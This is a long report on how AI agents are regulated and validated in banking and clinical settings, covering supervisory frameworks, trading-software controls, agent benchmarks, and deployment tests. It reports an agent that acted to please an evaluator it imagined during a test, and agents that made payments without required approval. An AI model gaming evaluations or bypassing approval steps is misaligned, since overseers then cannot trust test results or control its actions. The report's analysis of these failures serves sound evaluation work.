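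| Control | What prevents unauthorised or unsafe actions | The payment system refuses any credit above the limit, whatever the agent requests |
| Oversight | Who monitors the agent and who is accountable | A named manager receives the error figures and can suspend the agent |
| Resilience | How the bank detects, contains and recovers from failure | Analysts can take over the whole queue on the same day |
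| Assurance | What shows that the controls still work | Testers regularly try to obtain a credit above the limit |

Testing comes under assurance. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing may depend on how material the use is. The older validation principles "may be instructive", but a bank may need to adapt them to systems that respond differently to the same input or that a vendor keeps updating. For example, an annual validation provides little evidence about an agent if the vendor replaces its underlying model twice during the year.

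The OCC's monitoring components cover both average performance and rare events that could cause serious harm. An agent handling disputes might decide 99.5% of claims correctly and still pay the same organised group of fraudsters 200 times, because each of their claims looks ordinary on its own and the errors barely change the average.

The framework also distinguishes a human "in the loop", who approves each action before it happens, from a human "on the loop", who watches and has the authority and practical ability to intervene. If the dispute agent issues 400 credits in an eight-hour day, a supervisor on the loop has an average of 72 seconds for each one. Few people could read an account history that quickly, let alone all day. Unless the bank delays the credits or flags the unusual ones, the supervisor has the authority to intervene but little practical ability to do so.

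The risk tiers follow from the OCC's overarching principle that controls could become stricter as the potential consequences of failure or misuse grow. A bank may classify each use by its consequences, how much agency it gives the software and the degree of human oversight. Technical sophistication matters less. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions could present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with drafting. Morrison Foerster adds other factors, including whether the bank can reverse the action, how it affects customers and how broad the agent's permissions are.

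Under this approach, the same language model could belong in different tiers at the same bank. It would carry little risk if it summarised disputes for an analyst, more if it proposed credits for the analyst to approve, and still more if it paid the credits without approval. The bank would have to reassess the agent when it removed the approval step, even if the agent's instructions stayed the same.

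Reversibility is harder to judge than it looks. A bank is entitled to take back a provisional credit if the claim fails, but by then a fraudster may have emptied the account, or an honest customer may have spent the money on rent. The seriousness of an error also depends on who bears it, since $60 is trivial to the bank but may matter to the customer.

The OCC's principle is sensible and close to the IMDRF's treatment of autonomy as one factor in judging a medical device. But the framework contains no prescriptive requirements, so a bank that puts its dispute agent in a high tier still has to choose its own pass mark.

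### State examiners and supervisors abroad

State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, most of them small. *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026) reports that the agencies' umbrella group, the Conference of State Bank Supervisors, published a playbook in September 2026 with questions, documents and risk tiers that examiners may use when they inspect AI. Like the OCC's framework, the playbook is optional for examiners and sorts uses by risk. It may matter more in practice, because most state-supervised banks fall below the $30 billion threshold at which the federal model guidance is expected to be relevant. A small bank that buys a dispute agent from a vendor may have no validation team, but it can at least use the list of documents an examiner could ask for to decide what to demand from the vendor.

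The British definition of a model is broader than the US one, so a dispute agent would fit it more easily. The Prudential Regulation Authority's principles on model risk, which took effect in May 2024, cover methods with qualitative outputs. The regulator also asks banks to consider similar controls for complex rule-based software that affects important decisions. But the principles apply only to banks permitted to calculate capital with their own models, which excludes many smaller banks. The Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates how firms treat customers, has relied on its existing rules for AI and lets some firms test AI systems on real customers under its supervision.

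The EU's AI Act treats software that assesses a person's creditworthiness as high-risk, but not software that detects financial fraud. An agent that only pays or refers disputed transactions probably falls outside the high-risk category, but other EU law still applies to it. The Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks to test their computer systems and manage their technology suppliers. Payment law generally entitles a customer to a refund of an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day, whatever the agent's category under the AI Act.

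Singapore has gone furthest in addressing agents by name. In November 2025 the Monetary Authority of Singapore proposed AI risk guidelines that expressly cover agents and would apply to all financial institutions. Institutions would keep an inventory of their AI systems and rate each by its impact, its complexity and how heavily they rely on it. They would then set controls on testing, human oversight, monitoring and changes to match each system's rating.

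Singapore's proposal treats complexity as a factor in risk, whereas the OCC puts less weight on technical sophistication. A very simple program can empty an account, as the OCC's example implies, but a complex one is harder to test and more likely to behave in ways its owner doesn't expect. Perhaps the amount of evidence a bank needs should depend on how much harm a program could do, with complexity used to estimate how hard that evidence will be to get.

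### Rules for software that trades

Financial regulators have already dealt with software that acts on its own. Trading algorithms have long sent orders to stock exchanges without anyone reviewing each one, and their worst failures have happened very quickly.

On 1 August 2012 the US broker Knight Capital lost more than $460 million after about 45 minutes of faulty trading. According to a Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) order issued the following year, Knight had been updating the software that routed customers' orders to prepare for a new programme at the New York Stock Exchange. A technician copied the new code to only seven of the eight servers, and nobody checked the work.

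The new code reused a flag, a marker attached to an order, that had once switched on a function called Power Peg. Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left it on the servers. The function was meant to stop sending orders to the market once it had filled the customer's order, but in 2005 Knight moved the code that counted the filled shares and did not retest Power Peg afterwards.

When the market opened, the flag started Power Peg on the eighth server, which kept trading. From 212 customer orders, Knight made more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Staff trying to fix the problem removed the new code from the seven correctly updated servers, which started Power Peg on those as well. An internal system had sent 97 emails mentioning a Power Peg error before the market opened, but Knight had not designed them as alerts and nobody acted on them. The account that collected the unwanted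 shares had a $2 million limit, but the software did not block orders when the account went over it.

The SEC had already adopted a rule against this in 2010. Rule 15c3-5 requires brokers with market access to have controls that block orders that exceed preset credit or capital thresholds or that appear erroneous or duplicated. Knight was the SEC's first case under the rule and paid a $12 million penalty. Knight had a limit in its records, but it couldn't block any orders because nobody had connected it to the software that sent them.

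The EU's later rules, RTS 6, in force since January 2018, are more detailed about what happens before release. A firm has to test an algorithm in an environment separate from its live systems, then deploy it within preset limits on, for example, the number of instruments traded, the value of orders and the number of trading venues. It also has to show that its systems can cope with twice the highest message volume of the previous six months. In live trading, the software must block orders that exceed price, value or volume limits. If a strategy repeats more than a set number of times, it has to stop until a designated person switches it back on. This control is aimed at the kind of fault that Power Peg had. The firm also needs a "kill" function that can immediately cancel all its outstanding orders.

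Most of this carries over to the dispute agent. The bank can test it on a copy of the account ledger. It can start with one type of card and allow at most 50 credits a day of up to $25 each, so the agent can pay out at most $1,250 a day even if every decision is wrong. A hard limit is valuable because it caps the loss even when the error rate is unknown. Conventional code should enforce the limit, since a language model can misread an instruction to stay below it.

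A stop function is more complicated for disputes than for trading. Cancelling an unfilled order usually leaves the firm roughly where it was. When a bank stops its dispute agent, the legal deadlines on every open claim keep running, and someone has to find out which claims the agent left half finished. The bank therefore needs analysts who can take over, and it should rehearse the handover.

The trading rules also do not address how well an algorithm serves the client. They protect the market and the firm from faulty software, and RTS 6 requires tests that an algorithm does not contribute to disorderly trading. An algorithm can pass all of these tests and still serve the client poorly, just as a dispute agent could refer every claim to an overworked analyst without ever breaching a payment limit.

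### What could stand in for clinical validity

Financial validation can miss harm to customers, as a case from the pandemic shows. In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau and the OCC fined Bank of America a total of $225 million over unemployment benefits that it paid through prepaid debit cards. The bureau found that the bank had stopped reasonably investigating errors that cardholders reported, and had used an automated filter that froze accounts on a few simple signs of fraud. People entitled to benefits lost access to them, which could happen even if the filter applied its rules perfectly. The bureau brought its case under consumer-protection law, after the harm was done.

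Finance has no general counterpart to clinical validity, at least none that a US bank must establish before release. This is partly because supervisors developed model validation for estimates that a bank used in its own decisions, so the bank lost money if a loan model was wrong. Outcomes analysis of such estimates measures how accurate they were, whereas clinical validation, on the broad reading, establishes whether the patient is better off.

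A bank owes its customers lawful service but, unlike a doctor, doesn't promise to improve their lives. That difference matters for many products, but disputes are an unusually easy case because the law already specifies what the customer should get. Under Regulation E, a US bank generally has ten business days to investigate a reported error, and it can usually take up to 45 days if it provisionally credits the account within those ten. The bank can treat these legal requirements as a minimum standard and measure whether the agent meets it.

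Losses are the measure banks know best, but they are a poor measure on their own. Suppose 1,000 customers each dispute an $80 payment. One agent credits 700 of them immediately, and 14 of those claims are false. A more cautious agent credits 400, and 4 are false. If the bank recovers nothing, it loses $1,120 with the first agent and $320 with the cautious one. But the cautious agent immediately credits only 396 honest customers, compared with 686. The bank saves $800 by making 290 more honest customers wait, or less than $3 for each. Whether that is justified depends on how long they wait and how badly they need the money, which the loss figures don't show.

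A bank could use customer outcomes, losses and lawful treatment as a reasonable substitute for clinical validity. It would track how many legitimate claims it pays and how quickly, how many customers give up, what false claims cost, and whether it misses more deadlines or produces worse outcomes for some groups. The British Consumer Duty, in force since July 2023, comes closest to requiring this, because it obliges financial firms to act to deliver good outcomes for retail customers and to monitor whether they do.

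The hardest part is finding out which claims were valid. Nobody investigates a claim after the agent credits it and the bank closes it, so a false claim may never be discovered. The bank could fully investigate a random sample of credited claims, though this would take analysts' time. It would also have to include customers' interests in the agent's intended use. If the stated purpose is only to cut the cost of handling disputes, the agent can achieve it while honest customers wait longer than before.

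| Medical question | Nearest demand in finance | Evidence for the dispute agent | Where finance falls short |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid clinical association: is there a sound basis for the output or action? | Conceptual soundness | Past disputes show that the amount, the reporting date and the customer's history with the merchant help to separate good claims from false ones | The 2026 US model guidance excludes both agentic AI and rule-based code |
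| Analytical validity: does the system produce the right output or action, reliably and repeatably? | Testing, process checks, monitoring; for trading software, separate test environments, hard limits and a stop function | The agent finds the right transaction, applies the bank's rules, credits the account once and cannot exceed its limit | The trading rules don't apply to disputes, and each bank chooses its own pass mark |
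| Clinical validity: does using the system achieve its purpose for the people affected? | Partly outcomes analysis and consumer law; in Britain, the Consumer Duty | Customers with good claims get their money promptly, false claims cost an acceptable amount, and the bank meets its deadlines for all groups of customers | US banks have no general duty to show this before release |

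## Benchmark scores and what they can show

A bank that has to set its own pass mark for a dispute agent, or a clinic comparing two renewal agents, may start with published test scores. Many of these scores come from benchmarks, which are fixed, reusable sets of tasks with a scoring rule that let researchers compare systems. Older medical and financial benchmarks mostly consist of exam questions or questions about documents. A benchmark for agents also needs a simulated workplace, with records to read and tools to call.

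### A simulated hospital record

*MedAgentBench* (Jiang, Black and colleagues, 2025) tested agents on 300 tasks written by two doctors. The ten kinds of task include looking up a test result, recording a blood pressure and ordering a referral. The simulated record system holds the histories of 100 real Stanford patients under invented names and follows the data standard that most commercial record systems support.

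In one kind of task, the agent checks a patient's latest potassium level and orders a supplement if it is low. The instructions set the dose at 10 units for every 0.1 below the threshold, so a patient at 3.2 with a threshold of 3.5 should get 30. The agent has nine functions to call, at most eight turns and one attempt. A program compares lookup answers with a reference solution, and hand-written rules check the contents of orders. The simulator returns a success message without carrying out the order, so an agent that would overlook a rejected order could still pass.

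The best model in the first round, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, passed 69.67% of the tasks. It completed every one-step task but only 23% of those with three or more steps. A revised version of the benchmark improved the agent's instructions and gave it tools for arithmetic and formatting. *Medmarks* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 scored 91.0% with those changes, and 98.0% when it also had a memory that adds an instruction after each failure.

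### A simulated bank

*τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) presents τ-Banking, the closest match to the dispute agent, which is set in a fictional financial company. A language model plays the customer. The agent answers questions, looks up the company's rules in 698 documents and changes accounts. It starts with 14 tools and can find 51 more only by reading about them in the documents. In one case, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the agent has to cancel it because of the card's rules and recent transactions.

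The banking benchmark has 97 tasks, including disputed transactions, and each takes about 9.5 tool calls on average. After each task, a program compares the company's database with the correct final state. At first, the best model passed 25.52% of the tasks. Even when the researchers gave the agents the relevant documents, the best result was 39.69%, so finding the rules was only part of the difficulty. In Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent run of the same test, Qwen3.8 Max now leads with 51.3%. Two other models are within one point of it, which is about one task.

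Other recent benchmarks cover different clinical and financial work. *HealthAgentBench* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) sets 75 tasks on real scans, tissue slides and patient records. *Bank-World* (Rupawalla, 2026) gave four models 50 tasks at two simulated banks, eight times each. Vals AI's *Finance Agent v2* tests the research that a junior analyst does on company filings. The first version of Finance Agent had 537 questions, and the best model answered about 46.8% of them correctly (Milsom, 2025, *Benchmarking LLM Agents in Wealth-Management Workflows*).

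| Benchmark | Size | What decides success | Best score at first | Best later score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedAgentBench | 300 tasks | Reference answers and rules about the order | 69.67% | 98.0%, on the revised version with a memory |
| HealthAgentBench | 75 tasks | A pass criterion for each category | 57.3%, with late-2026 models | None yet |
| τ-Banking | 97 tasks | The final state of the database | 25.52% | 51.3% |
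| Finance Agent | 537 questions, then 927 | Three language models as judges | About 46.8% | 65.40%, on the harder second version |
| Bank-World | 50 tasks | Program checks and a language model as judge | 55.0% without a simulated colleague, 44.0% with one | None yet |

### The case for benchmarks

Benchmarks are cheap compared with any study involving patients or customers. The leading model on Finance Agent v2 costs $4.38 per question, so running it on all 450 questions in the private test set costs about $2,000. Vals AI has tested 81 models on the same questions, with the same tools and time limit, and no bank could arrange such a comparison with live customers. Ye and colleagues write that benchmarks also reveal failures early and make progress easier to track.

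Bank-World shows how a benchmark can reveal an error to a bank before it costs anyone money. In one task, the agent has to credit a business customer for returned goods and collect two processing fees. In 27 of 32 attempts, the agents deducted the fees from the credit and then charged them again, a mistake all four models made. In 23 of those attempts, the customer ended up $344.20 short.

A benchmark can also rule a system out. If an agent can't find the latest potassium result in a tidy simulated record, a clinic has little reason to trust it with a real one. But the bad result applies to the agent as the testers set it up, and a few lines of code could correct some faults. In MedAgentBench, Gemini 2.0 Flash produced invalid actions in 54% of cases, often because it wrapped its commands in extra formatting. Other models lost marks for answering in a full sentence when the scorer expected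 only a number.

Good scores are weaker evidence than bad ones. Suppose an agent passes all 300 MedAgentBench tasks. If the tasks were independent and typical of the clinic's work, the agent's true failure rate could still be as high as about 1% (the upper limit at 95% confidence), or ten in every 1,000 renewals. But the tasks are not independent. *PhysicianBench* (2026) points out that all 300 come from ten templates, with different patients filled in. If an agent tends to pass or fail a whole template at once, the sample is effectively ten, and the upper limit rises to about 26% of the kinds of task that the templates represent.

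### Leaked questions and used-up tests

Language models learn from huge collections of text, which may include a benchmark's questions and answers. Researchers call this contamination. A contaminated model may recall an answer that it could not have worked out, and the score alone won't show whether it did.

MedQA, a set of questions from the US medical licensing exam, has been public for years. In *From Small to Large* (2026), ten of fourteen models, including the small Qwen 3.5 9B, beat GPT-4's 2023 score of 86.1%, and the best reached 94.7%. Some of the gain is surely real, since models have improved at almost everything in that time, but nobody can tell from the scores how much of it comes from models having memorized the questions.

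MedQA is also close to saturation, meaning the best systems score so high that the test hardly separates them. Saturated tests still have uses. For its *τ²-Bench* results, OpenRouter chose a set of airline customer-service tasks because scores on them start high, which lets it compare the companies that host the models instead of the models themselves. The best model passed 80.0% of these tasks in November 2026.

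A benchmark score can also stay flat because some answers in the key are doubtful. On PubMedQA, which asks questions about research abstracts, the best result has risen only from 81.2% in 2023 to 81.6%. *From Small to Large* does not count that as saturation, but models have improved so much since 2023 that doubtful answers may explain some of the remaining errors.

Test builders have two main defences against contamination. The first is to keep questions private. Rupawalla does this with the Bank-World tasks, and Vals AI reports scores only from questions it has never released, but outsiders then can't check the answer key. The second is to keep adding new questions. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) draws on 185 medical evidence reviews published between July 2025 and September 2026. The best model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 0.411 out of 1 on a measure that combines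 accuracy and completeness, far below what such models score on exam questions. A model trained in mid-2026 could still have seen the older reviews.

Giving an agent a memory can cause a similar problem after training. GPT-4.1 scored 98.0% on MedAgentBench with a memory built from failures. If those failures came from the same ten templates as the scored tasks, the agent was partly learning the test, and its score would be a poor guide to its performance on other kinds of tasks.

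### Which patients, and which job

Stanford's 100 patients all had a sodium test ordered in hospital on the morning of 13 November 2023. People with stable high blood pressure who want another 90 days of tablets are mostly at home and much less ill. Jiang and colleagues also left out drugs that patients take only as needed. The simulated record could therefore be missing a prescription for ibuprofen for occasional knee pain, which is one of the most important things for a renewal agent to find.

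The mismatch is common in medical testing. Bedi and colleagues reviewed 519 evaluations of language models in health care in *JAMA* in 2025. Only 5% used data from real patient care, while 44.5% tested medical knowledge, for example with exam questions. Only one covered writing prescriptions. The studies date from before February 2024 and most concern chatbots, so the balance has probably improved since.

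Some benchmarks are deliberately harder than ordinary work. Liu and colleagues screened out categories that were trivial for the agents, and they bundled several questions into each task so that guessing would rarely succeed. An agent that answers each question correctly 90% of the time would pass only 59% of tasks that require five correct answers. The top score of 57.3% is therefore not an estimate of how often the agent would be right in a clinic.

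Another question is whether a test measures what its name suggests, which psychologists call construct validity. Snorkel AI has a benchmark for AI "as a financial analyst", on which GPT-5 scores 81%. On Finance Agent v2, which also tests financial analysts' work, the newer GPT 5.5 scores 51.76%. Both tests use company filings, but they differ in difficulty, tools and marking. Even within Finance Agent v2, the best score is 84.8% for earnings analysis and 34.5% for financial modelling. A vendor could truthfully advertise either number, but neither is much evidence of how well an agent would handle upset customers' calls about card payments.

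In *Measuring What Matters* (2025), Bean and colleagues worked with 29 expert reviewers to examine 445 language-model benchmarks from leading conferences. Many of the benchmarks tried to measure something as broad as reasoning or safety without a settled definition of it. Only 16% used statistical tests when comparing models, so readers of the rest can't easily tell whether a difference in scores is due to chance.

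### Answer keys, simulated customers and model judges

Mistakes in a benchmark can inflate an agent's score. τ-Banking belongs to a family of benchmarks that began with τ-bench, a test of customer service for airlines and shops. Zhu and colleagues reported in 2025 that an agent that did nothing passed 38% of the airline tasks, because the right outcome for many of them was to leave the database unchanged. Researchers have since revised the test, but *J-tau* (2026), which adapts it into Japanese, finds that the revised version still includes tasks that no agent can solve or that have no single right answer. It also finds that the benchmark's method of combining results overstates some models' performance.

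Shi and colleagues took more care with τ-Banking. Two reviewers who had not written the tasks checked each one, completed it by hand at least once, and later searched the agents' attempts for shortcuts. This makes errors in the answer key less likely, but the agents still follow a fictional company's rules.

The customers are also simulated. A model playing a customer usually stays on topic and gives the facts in its script, whereas a real customer may misremember the date or lose patience. *Lost in Simulation* (2026) concludes that simulated users are unreliable stand-ins for people in these tests. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares human and simulated customers on 165 τ-bench tasks and finds that they behave differently. This could matter a great deal for a dispute agent, because much of its evidence is what the customer tells it.

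An agent may also notice that it is being tested. In a trial run of Bank-World, Gemini 4 Argon had to credit a customer $204. It reasoned that "the evaluator must see two DEPOSIT transactions" and paid $121 and $83 separately. The split did not harm the customer, but a test is less informative when the agent acts to please an examiner it imagines.

When there is no single right output, benchmark builders often use another language model as the judge. These judges can favour answers that are long, confident or from their own model family. Rupawalla checked for this by having two models mark the same 1,600 attempts, and they agreed on about 97% of the individual criteria. On the tasks with a simulated colleague, Claude Opus 5.5 had the highest average under GPT-6.1 Sol's marks, while Gemini led by a tiny margin under Opus's own marks. It is mildly reassuring that neither judge ranked itself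 first on these tasks. But a close ranking can depend on which model does the marking, and two judges that agree may be making the same mistakes.

### What a score is evidence of

Benchmark scores depend on the software around a model as well as the model itself, though they are usually listed under the model's name. *MedHarnessBench* (2026) tested eight agents in three simulated health-care settings, with and without an extra layer of software designed for medical work. The layer raised the share of tasks that the agents completed within three tries in 19 of 24 comparisons. But with GPT-5.4 on administrative tasks, it lowered that share from 26.7% to 10.5%, even though the agent completed more of the intermediate steps.

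Benchmark scores are sometimes attributed to the wrong model. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* describes how, when Anthropic's safety filters flagged a prompt, the company's own apps passed it to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, which answered in Fable's place. Evaluators who connected to Fable directly got a refusal for the same prompts. Evaluators who didn't check the logs could therefore credit Fable with Opus 4.8's answers.

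All of these scores are evidence of technical performance. They are evidence of analytical validity only when the test uses the configured agent, with its actual model version, instructions, tools, permissions and human checks, on tasks that match the intended use. MedAgentBench doesn't meet that standard for the blood pressure clinic, because the agent in the test uses functions that the researchers wrote and no task involves renewing a prescription. The clinic could put its own agent into the simulator and write renewal tasks for it, but it would then be running its own test, not the published benchmark. No benchmark can show clinical validity, because no patient receives the treatment.

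### The argument against approval by benchmark

*Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (Payzun, Demirtaş and colleagues, 2026) argues that banks should never approve a language-model system on benchmark scores alone. Its authors work for Prometeia, an Italian company, and draw on their experience of validating such systems for financial institutions.

Benchmark scores can miss several ways these systems fail. A strong model can still give a bad answer if the software around it retrieves the wrong document. Public tests leave out a bank's own products, rules and risk appetite, and even tests written for finance reduce the work to fixed questions with reference answers. An agent may also reach the right answer after ignoring a limit on its permissions. A new model may score higher than the old one but handle tools or refusals differently.

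Payzun and colleagues want evidence on five things instead: the data, the design, the performance of the whole system, its use and governance, and the IT behind it. For the dispute agent, that evidence would cover whether its copy of the refund rules is current, why the bank chose that model, how often the agent credits the right account, who can suspend it, and what happens when the payment system goes down. The bank would use this evidence to decide whether to approve the agent, approve it with conditions, or reject it. Benchmarks would still help with comparing models and initial screening.

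The paper presents no data, but other results support much of its argument. The comparison in *MedHarnessBench* supports the paper's point about surrounding software. On replacing models, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that GPT-6 Astra scored 69% on a test of business workflows, against 60% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. But on a test of work from 44 occupations, the newer model's rating was about 45 points lower than the older model's. Under the usual formula for such ratings, a judge would prefer the older model's work about 56% of the time. A bank that upgraded because of the first test could be worse off on tasks like those in the second.

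Payzun and colleagues' argument about agents' steps is stronger against sets of questions and answers than against simulated workplaces that check what the agent did. In Bank-World's tasks without a simulated colleague, the agents made the right main decision in 574 attempts but left required actions undone in 173 of them. Where a payment needed approval, three of the four models paid without it, or paid a different amount from the one approved, in 41 of 188 attempts. These are the kinds of failure that Payzun and colleagues worry about, and a benchmark found them. They themselves call for more benchmarks of this sort.

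A bigger weakness is that Payzun and colleagues give no figures to show that banks which collect all the evidence in their five-part alternative have fewer bad outcomes than banks which collect less. They also set no pass marks, and their company has a commercial interest in thorough validation. It still makes sense to check permissions and fallback plans, because a bank can see how those would fail. But their case against relying on benchmarks is better supported than their case for this particular replacement.

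### Do scores predict results?

A bank could accept an artificial test if high scores reliably went with good results. *Beyond Static Leaderboards* (Patel, 2026) proposes judging benchmarks by this predictive validity, measured by how closely the ranking of agents on a benchmark matches their ranking on tasks from outside it. After reviewing fourteen studies of one industrial benchmark and seven earlier benchmarks, Patel concludes that overall rankings do not carry over well to new settings. He cites competitions in which the order changed between the public test and a hidden one. The paper ends with a design for a pilot study.

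*How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?* (2026) uses a benchmark score, together with simple features of each task such as the number of actions needed, to predict whether an agent will succeed. It tests the prediction for each of six models using data from the other five. The prediction explained about 15% of the variation in success. Given one successful run and one failed run, it ranked the successful one higher about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. That is useful for choosing between agents but much too imprecise for estimating an error rate, and six models are a small sample. The predicted outcomes were also test runs, with no real customers or patients.

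A study of real use would need to score each configured agent before release and afterwards measure the results that matter to the people affected. For dispute agents, these would include wrong credits per 1,000 claims and how long honest customers waited for their money. Researchers would then check whether agents with higher scores had better results across many banks. Scores could predict results less well when people work with the agents, since some studies have found that people using a model do worse than the model alone.

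Such a study also faces a selection problem. If banks only deploy agents that score above 90%, researchers see a narrow range of scores, and even a good benchmark may appear to predict very little. They would also need results from weaker agents, which no bank should allow to make decisions that affect customers. Researchers could get these results by running the weaker agents on live cases without putting their decisions into effect.

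## Tests of the agent as it will be deployed

Published scores can help a clinic choose a renewal agent, but the clinic has to test its own configuration of the agent before letting it send prescriptions. A tester runs the agent in a copy of the clinic's systems, on invented or copied cases, so that nothing reaches a pharmacy. The test is meant to establish analytical validity, which for an agent means taking the right actions for the right reasons every time.

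### Why a correct end state is not enough

The renewal agent has to get every step right, including the referral when a required fact is missing. The bank's dispute agent likewise has to find the right account and transaction, confirm when the customer reported the payment, and then credit the right amount.

An agent that doesn't check the kidney test results can still prescribe correctly if they are normal, but it would also renew the tablets of a patient with dangerously high potassium. To catch the fault, the tester has to read the agent's trace, or run a second case that differs only in the potassium result and see whether the agent's action changes.

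*From Evidence to Action* (Lin, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on this problem with 656 cases that use invented people and records, including 98 cases in healthcare operations and 144 in legal and financial operations. In 86 cases, the agent only judges whether a proposed action should go ahead. In the other 570, it works with tools. Some of these require it to investigate and then take no action, some require one action, and others require several linked actions, such as issuing a refund and then giving the customer the refund's reference number.

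A program records each fact the agent establishes, whom or what the fact concerns, and which tool call produced it. If the agent reads that one charge was $49.99, it has not established the amount of another charge, even if the two are equal. The agent can gather facts in any order, but it passes only if it has all the required facts before it acts and then uses the right tool, target and arguments.

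Lin and colleagues tested five models, each with two sets of surrounding software, and ran each combination three times per case. The ten combinations judged between 77.9% and 97.7% of the proposed actions correctly, but in cases that required exactly one action, they succeeded only 31.3% to 61.1% of the time. The main problem was trying to act too early, which agents did in 37.0% to 66.9% of the runs where they attempted an action. Once agents had gathered everything they needed, nine of the ten combinations succeeded at least 93% of the time.

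The researchers also removed a record that the action depended on. Across 43 cases and three combinations, the agents still acted in about half of the runs. In 65 of the 66 runs where they acted, they had called the tool that should have returned the missing record, though the trace doesn't show whether they noticed the gap. An explicit warning that missing evidence doesn't imply safety made no clear difference. A clinic can easily repeat this test by deleting the kidney result from a test record and checking that the agent refers the patient.

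Some of the failures would matter little in practice. In one case, Claude Opus 5 investigated a refund request properly and issued no refund, but failed because it reported "block" instead of "defer". The success rates are therefore a better measure of how often agents follow a strict procedure than of how often they cause harm. The scoring program seems accurate, since human reviewers disagreed with it on only 5 of 300 actions. The models tested included GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI has since replaced, and newer models may do better.

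The results also support testing the whole configuration. Qwen3.8-Flash's scores with its two sets of software were within three points of each other, but in 134 of 570 cases it succeeded with one set and failed with the other. A hospital that changes the software around the same model can't rely on its old test results, even if the average score stays the same.

Lin and colleagues could write exact requirements because they had invented the cases, but diagnosis is harder to reduce to a list. In *Guideline-Grounded Evidence Accumulation for High-Stakes Agent Verification*, Zhang, Seedat and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate each step of a diagnostic agent's trace against clinical guidelines, then converted the ratings into a probability that the diagnosis was right. For the three diseases in the study, the ratings reliably separated correct traces from incorrect ones only when the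 model used the guidelines. The probability could help a clinic choose which traces a doctor should read first, but it would make a poor pass mark on its own because it is another model's estimate.

### When the tools are wrong

An agent can call the right tool at the right time and still get a false answer. Zhang, Catalano and colleagues (2026) studied this in *Not All Evidence Is Admissible*, using a small vision-language model to check 400 photographs of the back of the eye for glaucoma. Three image-analysis tools each outlined the optic nerve head and calculated a ratio that doctors use to assess the disease. A tool that draws the outline in the wrong place still returns a ratio that looks as precise as a correct one.

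When the model received all three outputs, it got 178 cases wrong that it had got right without them. It was right in 83% of cases where all the tools were accurate, 61% where one was faulty, and fewer than half where two or three were. Yet its balanced accuracy, which gives equal weight to people with and without glaucoma, fell only from 0.636 to 0.627, so the tools must have corrected enough other answers to largely offset the new errors on that measure. A tester who compared only those two scores would have concluded that the tools made almost no difference.

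Taking the tools away would not be a general solution, because they raised balanced accuracy on chest X-rays from 0.676 to 0.821 and accuracy on medical exam questions from 65.0% to 72.3%. The researchers instead added a checker, a second copy of the model that received the image and the tool outputs but not the first copy's reasoning, and selected which outputs to pass on. The checker raised balanced accuracy for glaucoma to 0.730 but still let through about a fifth of the faulty outputs. These results all come from one model with 8 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may differ in the much larger models that vendors sell.

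The problem also occurs in larger models and outside medical imaging. *Agents' Overreliance on Unreliable Tools* (2026) tested 14 models by corrupting the results they received from web searches, code and a second AI agent. On average, the models adopted the false result more than a third of the time for every tool, and 68.0% of the time for web search. Some agents questioned the result in their reasoning, or even worked out the right answer, but still gave the user the false one without a warning. Instructing the models to verify results reduced the problem for all three tools.

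A clinic's tests should include tools that fail or return wrong data. The tester could make the tools return a potassium result in the wrong units, a record belonging to another patient with the same name, or an empty list from a drug-interaction checker that has timed out. An agent that treats the empty list as "no interactions" would probably pass every test in which the checker works.

### The arithmetic of steps and repeated runs

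Small error rates add up over a long task. If each of a task's *n* steps succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, they all succeed with probability *p*ⁿ. With 20 steps that each succeed 99% of the time, the whole task succeeds only about 82% of the time, so nearly one task in five contains an error. For the same 20-step task to succeed 99% of the time, each step could fail only about once in 2,000 attempts.

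Real steps are rarely independent. An agent that opens the wrong patient's record will get many later steps wrong. When errors cluster like this, more tasks finish without any error than the formula predicts. An agent may also notice and correct a mistake. The formula is still a useful warning that a vendor's figure of 99% accuracy per step does not mean the agent will handle 99% of patients without error.

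Testers can also run the same task several times. Researchers report two results from this, with confusingly similar names. "Pass^k" is the chance that all *k* runs succeed, and "pass@k" is the chance that at least one does. If the runs are independent and each succeeds with probability *p*:

pass^k = *p*ᵏ

pass@k = 1 − (1 − *p*)ᵏ

If an agent succeeds in 90% of runs and the runs are independent, it has about a 43% chance of succeeding eight times in a row and is almost certain to succeed at least once in eight runs. One success is enough for a programmer, who can generate eight versions of some code and keep one that works, but a clinic can't send eight prescriptions and keep the best. A patient who renews a prescription every 90 days makes about eight requests in two years, so on these assumptions more than half of such patients would experience at least one error.

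The assumption of independence can fail badly here too. An agent that always succeeds on 90 of 100 cases and always fails on the other ten also averages 90%, but it succeeds in all eight runs on 90% of the cases, rather than the 43% expected if runs were independent. The clinic would much prefer this agent, because a single run of each test case exposes the failures, and the clinic may be able to have similar cases referred to a person. An agent that fails one time in ten on every case may pass a case in testing and then fail on it when a real patient depends on the result.

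### How consistent agents are

In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran 18 models 20 times each on 507 simulated business tasks, such as processing a refund or updating an insurance claim, and checked the final records for missing, wrong or extra changes. Claude Opus 5 had the highest average success rate, 66.5%, and succeeded in all 20 runs on 47.5% of the tasks, or about 241. If every run had the same independent 66.5% chance of success, it would have done so on only about 0.03% of the tasks. Its failures were all on the other 266 tasks, where its success rate averaged roughly 36%.

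Other models were much less predictable. Qwen3.8-27B succeeded at least once on 89.35% of the tasks and every time on only 10.93%. Many failed runs in the study ended normally after valid changes to the records, so a bank that looked only for error messages would have missed them.

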